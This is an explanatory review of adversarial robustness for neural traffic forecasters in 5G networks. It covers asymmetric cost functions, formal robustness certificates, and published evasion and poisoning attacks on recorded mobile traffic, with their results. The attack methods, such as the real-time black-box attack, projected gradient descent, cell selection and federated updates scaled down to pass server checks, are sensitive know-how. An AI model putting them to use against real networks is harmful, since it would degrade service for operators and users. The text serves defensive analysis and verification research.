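# Verifying the adversarial robustness of learned traffic forecasters in telecom networks, and the limits of such guarantees

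## How networks use traffic forecasts, and what a robustness certificate says

A traffic forecaster is a learned model, today mostly a neural network, that predicts the future load on a network from recent load measurements. Capacity takes time to arrange, so telecom operators use forecasts to reserve computing power, radio spectrum or routes before the traffic arrives. These reservations depend on the measurements, so an attacker or a faulty probe that distorts the measurements also distorts the reservations. Robustness verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that this damage is limited. A successful proof, called a certificate, establishes that no change to the input within a stated limit can push the forecast outside a stated range.

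The need for forecasts grew with the fifth generation of mobile networks (5G). Its designers moved many network functions from dedicated hardware to software in datacentres, where an operator can enlarge or shrink them within minutes. They also introduced the network slice, a share of the physical network that the operator reserves for one service or customer. A slice often comes with a service-level agreement (SLA), a contract that fixes the quality the operator must deliver, usually with penalties. *α-OMC* (Bega, Gramaglia and colleagues, 2019) described the practice of the time as human-driven and reactive, with staff inspecting warnings after an indicator crossed a fixed threshold. It argued that this could not scale to networks that may need thousands of reconfigurations every few minutes. The forecasters in this literature are mostly research systems tested on recorded traffic. *On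 the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters* (Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil) notes that outsiders find it hard to get access to forecasters in operation.

### From a measured load to a reservation

*DeepCog* (Bega, Gramaglia and colleagues, 2019) describes a forecasting system for sliced 5G networks that makes a convenient example for following one forecast from beginning to end. Its data came from a mobile network with 470 base stations in a metropolitan region of about 100 square kilometres. Equipment at the network's gateway recorded how many bytes each service (YouTube, Facebook, Snapchat and others) carried, and the researchers treated each service as a separate slice. Each reading is the traffic of one slice at one base station during one five-minute slot.

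The model takes the last half hour of traffic from each of 470 base stations, as six readings. A preparatory step arranges the stations in a 47 by 10 grid, placing those whose traffic rises and falls together side by side, whatever their distance on the map. Base stations at two railway stations on opposite sides of a city can therefore be neighbours in the grid. Three convolutional layers, which look for local patterns, compress the six grids, and several fully connected layers turn the result into one capacity forecast for each datacentre. This forecast is the amount of capacity to reserve for the next five minutes, and the model is trained to set it above the expected load.

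Every five minutes, a new reading enters the window and the oldest drops out. Each reading is therefore an input to six successive forecasts, and a false one stays in the window for half an hour.

A separate program, here called the allocator, turns the forecast into reservations of processors, memory or spectrum. In the design set out in *AI-based Autonomous Control, Management, and Orchestration in 5G* (Bega, Gramaglia and colleagues, 2020), the allocator gives a slice more resources when the predicted load exceeds what the slice has, and takes resources back when a large part of them would be idle. *A Modular DTaaS Architecture for Predictive Slice Management in 6G Systems* (2025) describes a system that acts only when the forecast passes a safety threshold, and then chooses the extra capacity by minimising a weighted sum of waste and the probability of an SLA violation. *AZTEC+* (Alcalá-Marín,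 Bega and colleagues, 2025) gives each slice a dedicated capacity that stays fixed over a long interval, and divides a shared pool afresh in each short one. It does so because changing capacity causes delays, since a new virtual machine in a large public cloud takes more than 50 seconds to start. In all these designs, the neural network's forecast and the capacity a customer receives are different quantities, so a proof about the forecast does not automatically apply to the capacity.

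### The main uses and their time scales

Researchers have studied asymmetric costs most closely for slice capacity. DeepCog works in five-minute steps. The later framework by Bega and colleagues separates the decision about how much capacity a slice's functions get, which changes over tens of minutes, from the decision about where in the network those functions run, which changes over hours because moving them is disruptive. *Multivariate, Multi-step, and Spatiotemporal Traffic Prediction for NextG Network Slicing* (2023) presents slice forecasts up to 24 hours ahead.

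A cell divides its radio capacity among users in physical resource blocks, which are small portions of spectrum. In the system model of *Fast and Scalable Network Slicing by Integrating Deep Learning with Lagrangian Methods* (2024), a management program periodically gives each slice a budget in each cell, and the cell's scheduler then assigns individual blocks within that budget. A forecast can inform either decision. Larumbe-Lizarraga, Pereira and Vaca-Rubio (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Probabilistic Forecasting for Dynamic PRB Allocation in 5G Networks*, predict hourly demand for blocks over the coming week, whereas near-real-time radio controllers may adjust resources every few hundred milliseconds.

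Operators can also use forecasts to steer traffic. *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (Mehrnia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists rerouting among the actions a prediction can trigger. In *The TES framework*, Lo Schiavo, Garcia and colleagues (2026) train one version of their forecaster for load balancing. How often an operator can act on such a forecast depends on the size of the network. Alcalá-Marín and colleagues cite a delay of hundreds of milliseconds to change paths in a test network of five switches with precomputed routes, and a real network has thousands of switches.

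Finally, an operator can switch off a cell that it expects to be nearly idle. Mehrnia and colleagues put these energy-saving cycles at about an hour. Larumbe-Lizarraga and colleagues count a cell as ready for sleep when its allocation falls to 10% of capacity or less. In their experiment, two forecasters that aimed at the average demand would have allowed sleep in about 28% of the hours. The two trained to avoid shortages never did, because their allocations practically always stayed above 10%. Whether the same cell could sleep under the same traffic therefore depended on which forecasting error the designer chose to avoid.

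### Why the two errors cost different amounts

Under-provisioning means reserving less capacity than demand requires. Users then get slow or interrupted service, some leave for a competitor, and the operator may owe a penalty under the SLA. Over-provisioning means reserving more than demand requires. The surplus uses energy, ties up equipment and may leave another slice short of capacity. Operators generally prefer to over-provision, within reason.

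Ordinary training does not account for this preference. The usual loss functions (formulas that score each error during training), mean absolute error and mean squared error, penalize a forecast that is 5% too low exactly as much as one that is 5% too high. *Multivariate, Multi-step, and Spatiotemporal Traffic Prediction for NextG Network Slicing* notes that, as a result, violations and over-provisioning occur at nearly equal rates. An operator who reserved exactly what such a model predicts would run short about half the time.

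One remedy is to assign a higher cost to each unit of shortage than to each unit of surplus. Larumbe-Lizarraga and colleagues define the cost as c_u times the shortage plus c_o times the surplus. They show that the reservation with the lowest expected cost is a quantile of future demand, the level that demand stays below with probability c_u / (c_u + c_o). If shortage costs nine times as much as surplus, this probability is 9/10, so the operator should reserve enough to cover demand nine times out of ten. On data from the week after training, their best model built on this principle incurred 43.6% less cost than a neural network they had trained on squared error. The saving was about 36% against a classical statistical model, which had a lower cost than the network in their results, although they call the network the strongest conventional baseline.

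In DeepCog, Bega and colleagues instead treat every time slot with too little capacity as a violation that incurs a fixed fee β, however large the gap, while each unit of surplus capacity costs γ. Only the ratio α = β/γ matters for training. This ratio is the number of surplus units that cost as much as one violation. *Deep Neural Mobile Networking* (2020), which reuses the same loss, equates one violation with extra capacity worth α times the peak demand.

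This ideal cost has a flat stretch and a sudden jump, and the standard training method needs slopes to follow. Bega and colleagues therefore tilted both parts slightly and named the result α-OMC, for "Operator Monetary Cost". In the notation of Miermont and colleagues, let z be the forecast minus the demand and let δ be a small positive number. The loss is then:

- α − δz, when z is at or below 0 (too little capacity);
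- α − z/δ, when z lies between 0 and δα (a narrow transition);
- z − δα, when z is above δα (surplus capacity).

With Miermont and colleagues' settings (α = 1 and δ = 0.1) and traffic measured as a fraction of its peak, the values are as follows.

| Forecast minus demand (z) | Situation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | large shortage | 1.03 |
| −0.01 | tiny shortage | 1.001 |
| 0 | exact match | 1 |
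| 0.05 | inside the transition | 0.5 |
| 0.10 | small surplus | 0 |
| 0.40 | large surplus | 0.3 |

An exact match incurs as large a loss as a violation, and the loss reaches zero only at a surplus of δα, here a tenth of the peak. This is a side effect of the tilt and shrinks with δ. More importantly, the loss barely depends on the depth of a shortage. It is only about 3% higher when the forecast misses demand by 30% of the peak than when it misses by 1%. This suits a contract that counts the intervals in which the operator fell short, but it is a poor fit for a hospital's video link, where the size of the gap decides whether the picture freezes.

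Because demand is uncertain, a model that minimises this loss learns to reserve a margin above the likely demand. Reserving slightly more wastes capacity whenever demand stays below the reservation, but saves a fee whenever demand would have landed just above it. Under the ideal version of the cost, the best margin balances these two effects, which happens when F(c) = α·f(c), where F(c) is the probability that demand stays below the reservation c and f(c) is the probability density of demand at c. The margin therefore depends on how demand is spread around the reservation and does not correspond to a fixed quantile of demand.

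Bega and colleagues measured the benefit of the asymmetric loss by comparing DeepCog with four plain traffic predictors. At α = 2, they report gains of 273% to 381% over the best of the four, which must mean that its cost was roughly four to five times DeepCog's. This comparison favours DeepCog because only DeepCog was built to minimise the cost being measured. A fairer comparison is with a plain predictor plus a constant safety margin. With a margin of 5% of peak traffic, that predictor still cost 140% to 400% more than DeepCog. With the best constant margin, which can be found only in hindsight, it cost from under 1% to about 60% more, depending on the case. So a good part of the gain comes from having a margin of the right size, and the rest from letting the model vary it.

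The operator chooses the ratio α. When Bega and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 5, violations became rarer and surplus grew in all 15 combinations of service and datacentre they examined. Datacentres near the antennas needed larger margins than those in the network core, where traffic is smoother because it combines many cells.

### What a certificate says

All these results are averages over recorded traffic. They show the cost of a forecaster on ordinary days, but they do not bound what it will do when someone has altered a reading. Researchers have already successfully attacked forecasters of the DeepCog type, and a certificate is meant to provide the missing bound.

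Write f for the forecaster and x for a window of readings. Choose a set S(x) of altered windows, for instance all those in which each reading differs from the original by at most 5% of the peak. Choose also a set T of acceptable forecasts, for instance all those of at least 7 Gbit/s. A certificate is a proof of this statement:

For all x′ in S(x), f(x′) lies in T.

The set S(x) is the input specification, and the condition expressed by T is the output specification. People choose both before any proof begins, and the proof does not show whether they chose well. The certificate also does not take into account the demand that actually arrives. A model that reserves 8 Gbit/s at every hour of every day would receive the certificate just described for any S(x), but it would reserve too little capacity each evening that demand reached 9 Gbit/s.

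A small example makes the definitions easier to handle. It is invented, and far simpler than any real forecaster. Loads are fractions of a peak of 10 Gbit/s, x1 is the previous reading, x2 is the current one, and the reserved capacity is

y = 0.2 + x2 − 0.5·max(0, x2 − x1).

The model starts from the current load and adds a margin of 0.2. If the load has just risen, it subtracts half of the rise, as though that half were a passing spike. The function max(0, ·) is the ReLU that DeepCog uses between its layers, so the example behaves like a neural network with a single ReLU unit. When the load is steady at x1 = x2 = 0.6, the model subtracts nothing and reserves 0.8, or 8 Gbit/s. If the previous reading had been 0.4, the model would have reserved 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.7 for the same current load. The previous reading can therefore change the reservation even when the current one is correct.

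Suppose the operator wants a reservation of at least 0.78 whenever each reading is within 0.05 of 0.6. An attacker who lowers the current reading to 0.55 and leaves the previous one unchanged gets a reservation of 0.75. This one input proves that the forecaster doesn't meet the requirement. A failed attack wouldn't prove that the forecaster meets it, because a better attack might find an input that the first one missed.

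Now suppose the operator requires only 0.7. A test would run the model on a sample of altered readings. The four extreme pairs, in which each reading is either 0.55 or 0.65, give 0.75, 0.75, 0.8 and 0.85, which all pass. But the set contains infinitely many pairs, and in a neural network with many units the lowest output may occur inside the set, at a pair that was not tested. Even a test with a million samples can miss it. Such a test can estimate how often the model fails on inputs like those sampled, but an attacker needs only one failure and will search for it. Ruling out every failure requires a proof that covers all the pairs.

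Proving such statements by hand is infeasible for a network of realistic size, so researchers use a verifier, software that tries to prove or refute them, often by computing bounds on the output. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves or refutes every property. A certificate can be relied on only if the verifier is sound. A verifier that returned "unknown" for every query would be sound but useless, while a complete one may need longer than the five minutes for which the forecast is valid.

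A sound but incomplete verifier can therefore return "unknown" even when no permitted change could push the reservation below 0.7. The operator still has to decide what to reserve, without having learned anything about the model's safety.

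## Attacks on traffic forecasters, and why operators want proofs

In an evasion attack on a traffic forecaster, the attacker alters the readings that the trained model receives. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training, so that the model forecasts badly even from unaltered readings. Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of attack on recorded mobile traffic. The certificate defined above concerns evasion, because the trained network f is fixed and only its input varies.

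### An attack in real time

The best-known methods for fooling neural networks come from image recognition, where the attacker has access to the whole image and knows the correct answer in advance. An attacker targeting a running forecaster has neither advantage, so Miermont and colleagues built three restrictions into the attack in their June 2026 study. The attacker can change only the newest reading, because the model has already used the older ones. The attacker does not know the upcoming demand. Each changed reading also stays in the input window, where it affects later forecasts.

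Their hypothetical attacker can see a cell's load as the network records it, and can submit inputs to the forecaster and see its forecasts. This is a black-box attack because the attacker doesn't know how the model works inside. Someone who couldn't query the forecaster would train a substitute model on the observed traffic and hope that inputs that fool the substitute also fool the original. To raise a reading, the attacker generates traffic from devices connected to the cell. To lower one, the attacker disconnects devices that had been transmitting constantly, which can reduce the reading by a tenth of the peak load only if those devices had been adding that much. In the experiments, the researchers simply subtracted the amount from the recorded traffic, down to a fixed minimum.

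In each interval the attack takes four steps:

1. Predict the load in the next interval with a separate forecasting model.
2. Obtain three forecasts from the target: one from the true current reading, one with that reading raised by a fixed amount ε, and one with it lowered by ε.
3. Compute what each forecast would cost the operator if the predicted load arrived. The cost is α-OMC, the asymmetric loss that the target's training minimised.
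4. Apply the change with the highest cost, or no change if both would cost less than the true reading.

The target was a simplified DeepCog without the grid of neighbouring base stations. The researchers trained a separate model for each cell to forecast the next interval from that cell's last six readings. They used one dataset from the operator Telecom Italia, covering the centre of Milan, and another from a forecasting challenge of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The results below are for changes equal to 10% of peak traffic.

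| | Milan | ITU |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | November 2013 to January 2014 | released in 2024 |
| Interval between readings | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| Cells | 25 | 30 |
| Training and test periods | 3 weeks and 3 weeks | 4 weeks and 1 week |
| Mean α-OMC, normal and under attack | 0.13 and 0.31 | 0.13 and 0.23 |
| Share of SLA violations, normal and under attack | 2.9% and 10.5% | 2.3% and 4.4% |
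| Average change in the forecasts | 20.83% | 17.16% |

A day has 144 ten-minute intervals, so an average Milan cell went from about four shortages a day to about fifteen.

The researchers made the load prediction in step 1 by adding random error to the true future load, rather than by running a forecasting model. They tested two mean squared errors: 0.025, which they consider typical of a good forecaster, and 0.10. The figures in the table assume the smaller error. In a further experiment, they gave the attacker the true future load, which no real attacker could have. The mean cost in Milan then rose to 3.1 times its normal level, compared with 2.4 times in the main experiment.

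Random errors in the readings would also make forecasts worse, so Miermont and colleagues ran a control that raised or lowered each reading on a coin flip. The deliberate attack did more damage than these random changes on both datasets. It did more damage when the attacker predicted load more accurately, but doubling the change from 5% to 10% of the peak made a larger difference. Once the attack stops, the altered readings leave the window one at a time. The next forecast is affected most, the one after it is still noticeably affected, and the following four gradually return to normal.

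### Why similar shifts did unequal harm

Violations rose by a factor of 3.6 in Milan but only 1.9 in the ITU data, although the attack moved the forecasts by similar amounts in both datasets and both groups of models started from the same mean cost. Miermont and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the margin between forecast and demand. The Milan models often reserved barely more than the demand that arrived, so a modest reduction in the forecast produced a shortage. The ITU models tended to leave wider margins.

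Two hypothetical forecasts show how α-OMC hides this difference. With the study's settings (α = 1 and δ = 0.1), a forecast that exceeds demand by 0.08 of the peak costs 0.20, because it lies in the steep transition between shortage and surplus. A forecast that exceeds demand by 0.30 also costs 0.20, because it wastes capacity. If an attacker can move either forecast by 0.10, pushing the first one down creates a shortage and raises its cost to about 1.00. Pushing the second one down would save the operator money, so the attacker pushes it up instead, which raises its cost to 0.30. The same shift adds 0.80 to the first forecast's cost and 0.10 to the second's. An operator who looked only at the average cost would rate the two forecasts equally, and a proof that no attack can move them by more than 0.10 would hold for both.

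The increase in α-OMC also overstates the harm to customers, so the violation rates are a better guide to what they would notice. A violation costs about 1, so the additional violations in Milan (7.6 percentage points) account for at most about 0.08 of the 0.18 increase in mean cost. In the ITU data they account for about 0.02 of 0.10. The rest must come from larger surpluses and from forecasts in the steep transition, where the cost can be nearly as high as for a shortage even though the customer still has enough capacity.

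### Retraining on attacked data

Traffic patterns change, so operators have to retrain their forecasters periodically. An operator who has not noticed an attack will retrain on the altered readings. To measure the effect, Miermont and colleagues trained Milan models entirely on attacked data and tested them on two and a half weeks of clean traffic. The table gives the increase in mean α-OMC over models trained on clean data.

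| Size of change (share of peak) | Coin flip | Poor load prediction | Good load prediction | True future load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The attack with perfect foresight does the most harm to a running model and almost none through retraining, while the coin-flip attack does the most harm through retraining. The researchers suggest this may be because well-aimed changes form a regular pattern, which a new model can learn without losing accuracy on clean traffic, while random changes act as noise. They do not discuss why the attack with a good load prediction did less damage at 20% of the peak than at 10%.

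They also find the result encouraging for adversarial training, in which the operator deliberately trains a model on attacked examples to make it more robust. The experiment shows that such training need not ruin performance on clean traffic, but the researchers did not attack the retrained models again to see whether they had become harder to fool.

Miermont and colleagues list several limits of their study. They did not test a deployed forecaster, and few suitable datasets are public. They forecast only one interval ahead. A real attacker would have to build a load predictor from whatever traffic they could observe, and might have to work with a substitute for the target model, which could weaken the attack. The study also used a simplified version of DeepCog, so it does not show what happens when a model takes input from hundreds of base stations together.

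### Earlier attacks on other parts of the system

When a forecaster uses data from many base stations, altering all of them would be impractical, so an attacker must choose which ones to disturb. *Spotting Deep Neural Network Vulnerabilities in Mobile Traffic Forecasting* (2023) introduced DeExp, a tool that ranks base stations by their influence on a forecast. It uses explainable AI methods, which score each input by its contribution to the output. *DEEXP* (Moghadas Gholian, Fiandrino and colleagues, 2025) extended the tool and tested it on a much larger scale.

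They trained 1,764 small models on traffic from Milan and 2019 traffic from another European city. Half forecast capacity, as DeepCog does, and half forecast plain traffic. Each model took the last three ten-minute readings from a block of 25 map cells and made a forecast for the centre cell. The attacker could only add traffic, for instance from hijacked phones. The researchers did not let the attacker remove traffic because they assumed that this would require radio jamming, which operators can easily detect.

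Adding up to 10% of the average traffic at the cells DeExp selected raised the forecasting error by as much as 100%, and adding about 20% raised it by as much as 250%. These are maxima for the worst-affected tenth of the models, so the typical damage was smaller. Busy cells were no more vulnerable than quiet ones, so an operator cannot find the weak points by looking for the busiest antennas. The correlation between a cell's rank by traffic and its rank by the damage it could cause averaged between −0.06 and 0.01 across the four combinations of city and forecaster.

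Selecting the cells relied on access to the trained model. Moghadas Gholian and colleagues describe a less capable attacker who does not know the model and hits an influential cell by luck. The 250% figure therefore shows how vulnerable the models are but is a poor estimate of what that attacker would usually achieve.

In *Breaking Boundaries*, Ilbert, Hoang and colleagues (2023) gave the attacker complete knowledge of the model and let them alter any reading at any of 100 base stations in Milan. The forecaster predicted hourly call volume from the volumes one, two and 24 hours earlier. They call the attack poisoning, but the damage they report comes from altered inputs to trained models, which is evasion. The attack, called projected gradient descent, calculates which way to move each reading to increase the error and takes a small step in that direction. If a reading leaves the permitted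 range, the method moves it back to the edge. Ilbert and colleagues repeated this ten times for each input.

They compared an ordinary forecaster, an adversarially trained one, and a combined system. In the combined system, a classifier detected altered inputs and a second network cleaned them before they reached the ordinary forecaster. These are the mean squared errors when the attacker altered every reading at every station by up to the stated share of the traffic range.

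| Model | Clean data | Up to 10% | Up to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecaster | 0.0173 | 0.0360 | 0.1145 |
| Adversarially trained forecaster | 0.0509 | 0.0532 | 0.0579 |
| Detection and cleaning | 0.0188 | 0.0327 | 0.0760 |

Adversarial training made the forecaster almost insensitive to this attack but nearly tripled its error on ordinary days. The combined system kept most of the accuracy on clean data, even though its classifier mistook about 39% of the clean inputs for altered ones. It did worse than adversarial training under the 30% attack. Ilbert and colleagues still prefer it because they consider an attack on all 100 stations at once implausible.

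In the earliest of these studies, *Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, Zheng and Li (2022) assumed that 20 of 100 base stations were malicious and that each of these knew only its own traffic. In their centralised setting, all stations send their records to a server, which trains one model. A malicious station shifts its records by up to 20% of their range, with the shifts chosen to make a model trained on them forecast badly. To find such shifts, it trains stand-in models on its own data and alters only about a fifth of the examples at a time, to imitate a training set in which most of the data are honest. The attack raised the mean squared error for Internet traffic in Milan from 0.108 to 0.368. Across all 12 combinations of model, region and traffic type, the error rose by 28% to 240%.

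Zheng and Li also attacked federated learning, where stations keep their records private, train the model locally and send only their changes to the server. When malicious stations reversed the direction of the previous change and multiplied it by 1,000, the error grew by a factor of more than 100 million. An operator would be unlikely to keep such a model in service, and a server can block the attack by rejecting unusually large changes. Attacks scaled down to pass this check are more worrying. Even when the server also discarded the changes that differed most from the rest, these attacks raised the error by 5% to 91%, depending on the region and traffic type.

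A certificate of robustness to small input changes does not protect against poisoning, because a poisoned model can be stable under those changes and still reserve far too little capacity.

### Why a failed attack proves little

All these experiments measure damage from attacks that somebody thought of and carried out. Write h(x′) for the harm that an altered window x′ causes, for instance the amount by which the forecast falls, and let H be the largest harm that any window in the permitted set S(x) can cause. An attack tries some of these windows, and the worst harm it finds, A, cannot exceed H. A sound verifier works from the other side and proves that no permitted window causes more harm than some number U. Together they give

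A ≤ H ≤ U.

An attack thus gives a lower bound on the worst case, and a certificate gives an upper bound. If an attack fails, A is small, but H could still be any larger value.

The small forecaster from the previous section, y = 0.2 + x2 − 0.5·max(0, x2 − x1), illustrates both bounds. When both readings are 0.6 and each may change by 0.05, a tester who tries only higher readings never gets a reservation below the normal 0.8, and might conclude that the forecast cannot fall. The attack described there lowers the current reading and gets 0.75, so A is at least 0.05. An upper bound comes from bounding each term of the formula separately. The current reading is at least 0.55 and the rise between the readings is at most 0.10, so y is at least 0.2 + 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.70 and U is 0.10. The attack found the true worst case, a drop of 0.05, but the upper bound was needed to rule out a much larger drop.

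The DeExp experiments give an example of the tester's mistake. Moghadas Gholian and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack that changes many inputs at once in the direction that increases the model's error. When the attack could only add traffic, it caused large surpluses but almost no shortages. An evaluator who stopped there could have concluded that extra traffic only makes the operator reserve too much. The researchers then tried adding traffic to each of the 25 cells separately. This caused significant shortages, because extra traffic in one cell can lower the forecast for another. The search was still limited because it did not try combinations of cells.

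In the Milan experiment, Miermont and colleagues call the attacker with perfect foresight an upper bound, which is true for their attack method but not for H. Their method considers three versions of the current reading and looks one interval ahead. An attacker who planned several intervals ahead, accepting less damage now for more later, might do greater damage overall.

Ilbert and colleagues argue that a model's robustness could be "sufficiently validated" if it withstands an attacker with complete knowledge. But such an attacker can still miss the worst input, for example by stopping after ten steps of projected gradient descent. Ilbert and colleagues also calculated their attacks against the ordinary forecaster and then applied the altered inputs to the defended models. An attacker who knew about the classifier and the cleaning network would search for inputs that get past both. The errors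 of the defended models in the table above are therefore also lower bounds on the worst-case error, and possibly weak ones.

This is the main reason an operator with an SLA would want a proof. The remedies that Miermont and colleagues propose include hiding load data from outsiders, adversarial training and detecting manipulated readings. Each may reduce the damage from known attacks, but none produces a value for U. Without one, the operator cannot say how much spare capacity would cover every permitted manipulation. None of these four groups calculated such a bound for its forecaster.

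Attacks remain useful alongside a verifier because refuting a false guarantee with an attack usually takes far less computing time than a proof. When the worst result an attack finds (A) is close to the verifier's upper bound (U), the operator knows the true worst case almost exactly. A wide gap may mean that the attack was weak or that the bound was loose, and the operator can't tell which from A and U alone.

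### Whether European law requires a proof

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets robustness requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure. The Act's recitals define that infrastructure by reference to a 2022 directive on critical entities, which lists providers of public communications networks. A mobile network can therefore qualify, but a forecaster used in it is high-risk under this entry only if it is a safety component.

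An ordinary capacity forecaster is probably not a safety component under the EU AI Act. The Act's recitals describe safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect its physical integrity, or people's health and safety, but are not necessary for it to function. Their examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. A program that decides how much capacity a video slice receives is part of the network's normal operation. The classification is less clear for a forecaster that reserves capacity for ambulance crews or remote surgery, because the Act's general definition also covers components whose failure endangers health or safety.

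For systems that fall under the entry, Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It lists data poisoning and adversarial examples among the threats, and requires measures against them "where appropriate". Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider set in advance. Neither article requires a mathematical proof. A provider could submit a certificate as evidence of robustness, but could also rely on tests and monitoring.

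These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the start date for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (*National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Even once the duties apply, the Act will not specify how large an input change a forecaster must withstand, so an operator who wants a certificate will have to choose and defend that limit.

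## Which input changes a certificate should cover

Robustness research usually lets every reading move up or down by at most a fixed amount ε. If x_t is a true reading and d_t is the change to it, the input specification is

|d_t| ≤ ε for every reading in the window.

Mathematicians call this set an ℓ∞ ball, but it is shaped like a box because the attacker can choose each reading independently from its own interval. Ilbert and colleagues used it in their Milan experiments, with ε between 0.1 and 0.4 of the traffic range in the training data, for every reading at every base station. The box is simple to define and convenient for verifiers, but it often includes changes that attackers and faults couldn't cause in a real network, and it sometimes leaves out changes they could.

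### Where false readings come from

When an attacker's phones add traffic to a cell, the base station measures the load correctly, but the reading becomes a poor predictor of ordinary customers' demand in the next interval. The attacker can lower a reading by at most the traffic those phones were already sending. If they normally contribute b and could contribute c more, the change in the reading, d_t, satisfies −b ≤ d_t ≤ c. Miermont and colleagues add that the attacker has to estimate the load, for instance by listening to unencrypted control messages with a commercial software radio, and then react before the interval ends. This is feasible only if each reading covers several minutes.

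An attacker who controls the measurement channel can falsify readings without using any phones. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) describes this case as a data stream in which the forecaster receives y + a instead of the true value y. The false part a can be positive or negative, and the cell's capacity does not limit it. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (2024), the attacker uses fake base stations to inject traffic data into training. If a fake station reported to a running forecaster instead, there would be no true reading from which to measure ε.

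Accidental faults can change inputs more than either kind of attack. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) examines five years of major outages in a large cloud provider's wide-area network, which connects distant sites. More than a third of the outages began with incorrect inputs to the program that chooses routes. That program depends on measurements similar to a forecaster's. In one outage, a faulty update counted only part of the demand. In another, an update did not wait for all routers to respond, and the resulting network map omitted about a third of the network's capacity. The paper also describes a router bug that duplicated messages, where one of the two copies reported that no packets had arrived.

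If the true load is 0.6 of the peak, a false zero is a change of 0.6, which lies outside even the largest box that Ilbert and colleagues used. Raising ε to 0.6 for every reading would cover it, but would also admit almost any window. It is better to describe the fault itself by allowing each reading to be either correct or zero. Six readings with two possible values each give only 64 windows, and the operator can run the model on all of them without a verifier. DeepCog's input has 2,820 readings (six from each of 470 stations), so checking one false zero in any position takes 2,820 runs, and checking every pair takes about four million more. A delayed counter that repeats the previous value also gives a finite list of cases. A counter that misses an unknown share of the traffic can report anything between zero and the true load, so that case needs a proof.

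### What each restriction does to the reservation

The small forecaster from the earlier sections, y = 0.2 + x2 − 0.5·max(0, x2 − x1), shows how much the input specification matters. Both true readings are 0.6, so the normal reservation is 0.80.

| Permitted changes | Formula | Possible reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Both readings, up or down | −0.1 ≤ d1 ≤ 0.1 and −0.1 ≤ d2 ≤ 0.1 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
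| Both readings, relative to current load | each change at most 10% of its reading, here 0.06 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Both readings, with a total budget | sizes of d1 and d2 add up to at most 0.1 | 0.70 to 0.85 |
| Newest reading only | d1 = 0 and −0.1 ≤ d2 ≤ 0.1 | 0.70 to 0.85 |
| Newest reading only, added traffic only | d1 = 0 and 0 ≤ d2 ≤ 0.1 | 0.80 to 0.85 |

When only the newest reading can change, lowering it to 0.5 gives 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.70. Raising it to 0.7 gives 0.2 + 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.85, because the model subtracts half of the apparent rise. An attacker who can raise both readings removes that rise and gets 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.90.

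An attacker who can only add traffic cannot push the reservation below 0.80, and so cannot trick this forecaster into under-provisioning. The attacker could still use up the reserved capacity with real traffic, but a proof about the forecast doesn't address ordinary flooding of this kind. The result holds because a higher reading never lowers the reservation in this formula. Larger networks may not have this property. Moghadas Gholian and colleagues found that extra traffic in one cell can lower the forecast for another, so an operator still needs a proof to rule out shortages caused by added traffic.

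Loads also cannot be negative, which narrows each reading's interval to

max(0, x_t − ε) ≤ x_t + d_t ≤ x_t + ε.

Traffic cannot fall below zero, which matters mostly at night. A cell at 0.03 of its peak can lose only 0.03, even if ε is 0.1. This lower limit has to be in the same units as the model's input. Miermont and colleagues rescale traffic so that the quietest training reading becomes 0 and the busiest becomes 1. If the quietest reading was not completely idle, an idle cell is slightly below 0 on this scale. Traffic from devices also cannot push the load above the cell's capacity, which sets an upper limit.

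*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) is the source of the relative limit in the table and tests it on electricity and road data with |d_t| ≤ 0.1·|x_t|. The limit suits a counter that misses a roughly constant share of packets, but it poorly describes an attacker who uses phones to add traffic. Fifty phones can add about as much traffic at four in the morning as at noon, yet the relative limit allows the smallest change when the cell is quietest.

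A total budget, |d_1| + … + |d_T| ≤ B, describes an attacker who pays for data or wants to avoid attention. With B = 0.1, being able to change the older reading does not help the attacker in the table.

### The fixed past and overlapping windows

The attacker in Miermont and colleagues' study cannot change past readings, so when the attack begins, d_s = 0 for every reading s except the newest. Each new interval can add another false reading to the window. After six intervals, all six readings in a DeepCog window may be false, and the set of possible windows is the full box again. An operator who doesn't know when an attack started therefore cannot rely on a certificate that covers only the newest reading.

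Whether past readings are fixed also depends on how the software stores them. If the forecaster keeps its own copy of each reading, an attacker cannot later change that copy through the measurement channel. If it fetches the whole window from a database for each forecast, an attacker who can write to the database can also rewrite past readings. In that case, Ilbert and colleagues are right to assume that the attacker can alter any past reading.

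Overlapping windows add a restriction that still applies in a long attack, because a false reading has the same value in every forecast that uses it. Su and colleagues express this by giving each moment t a single change p_t, which must appear in every window containing that moment. Six successive forecasts from one station's data have 36 window positions but only 11 different readings.

Many earlier attacks calculated the changes for each window separately, so a past reading that appeared in two windows could be given two different values. To compare these attacks with their own, Su and colleagues chose one of the conflicting values at random. On data from electricity transformers, the strongest of the repaired attacks raised the mean squared error by an average of 6.4% across four models, while an attack designed to change each reading the same way in every window raised it by 10.9%. Testing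 with attacks that are made consistent only afterwards can therefore underestimate the harm.

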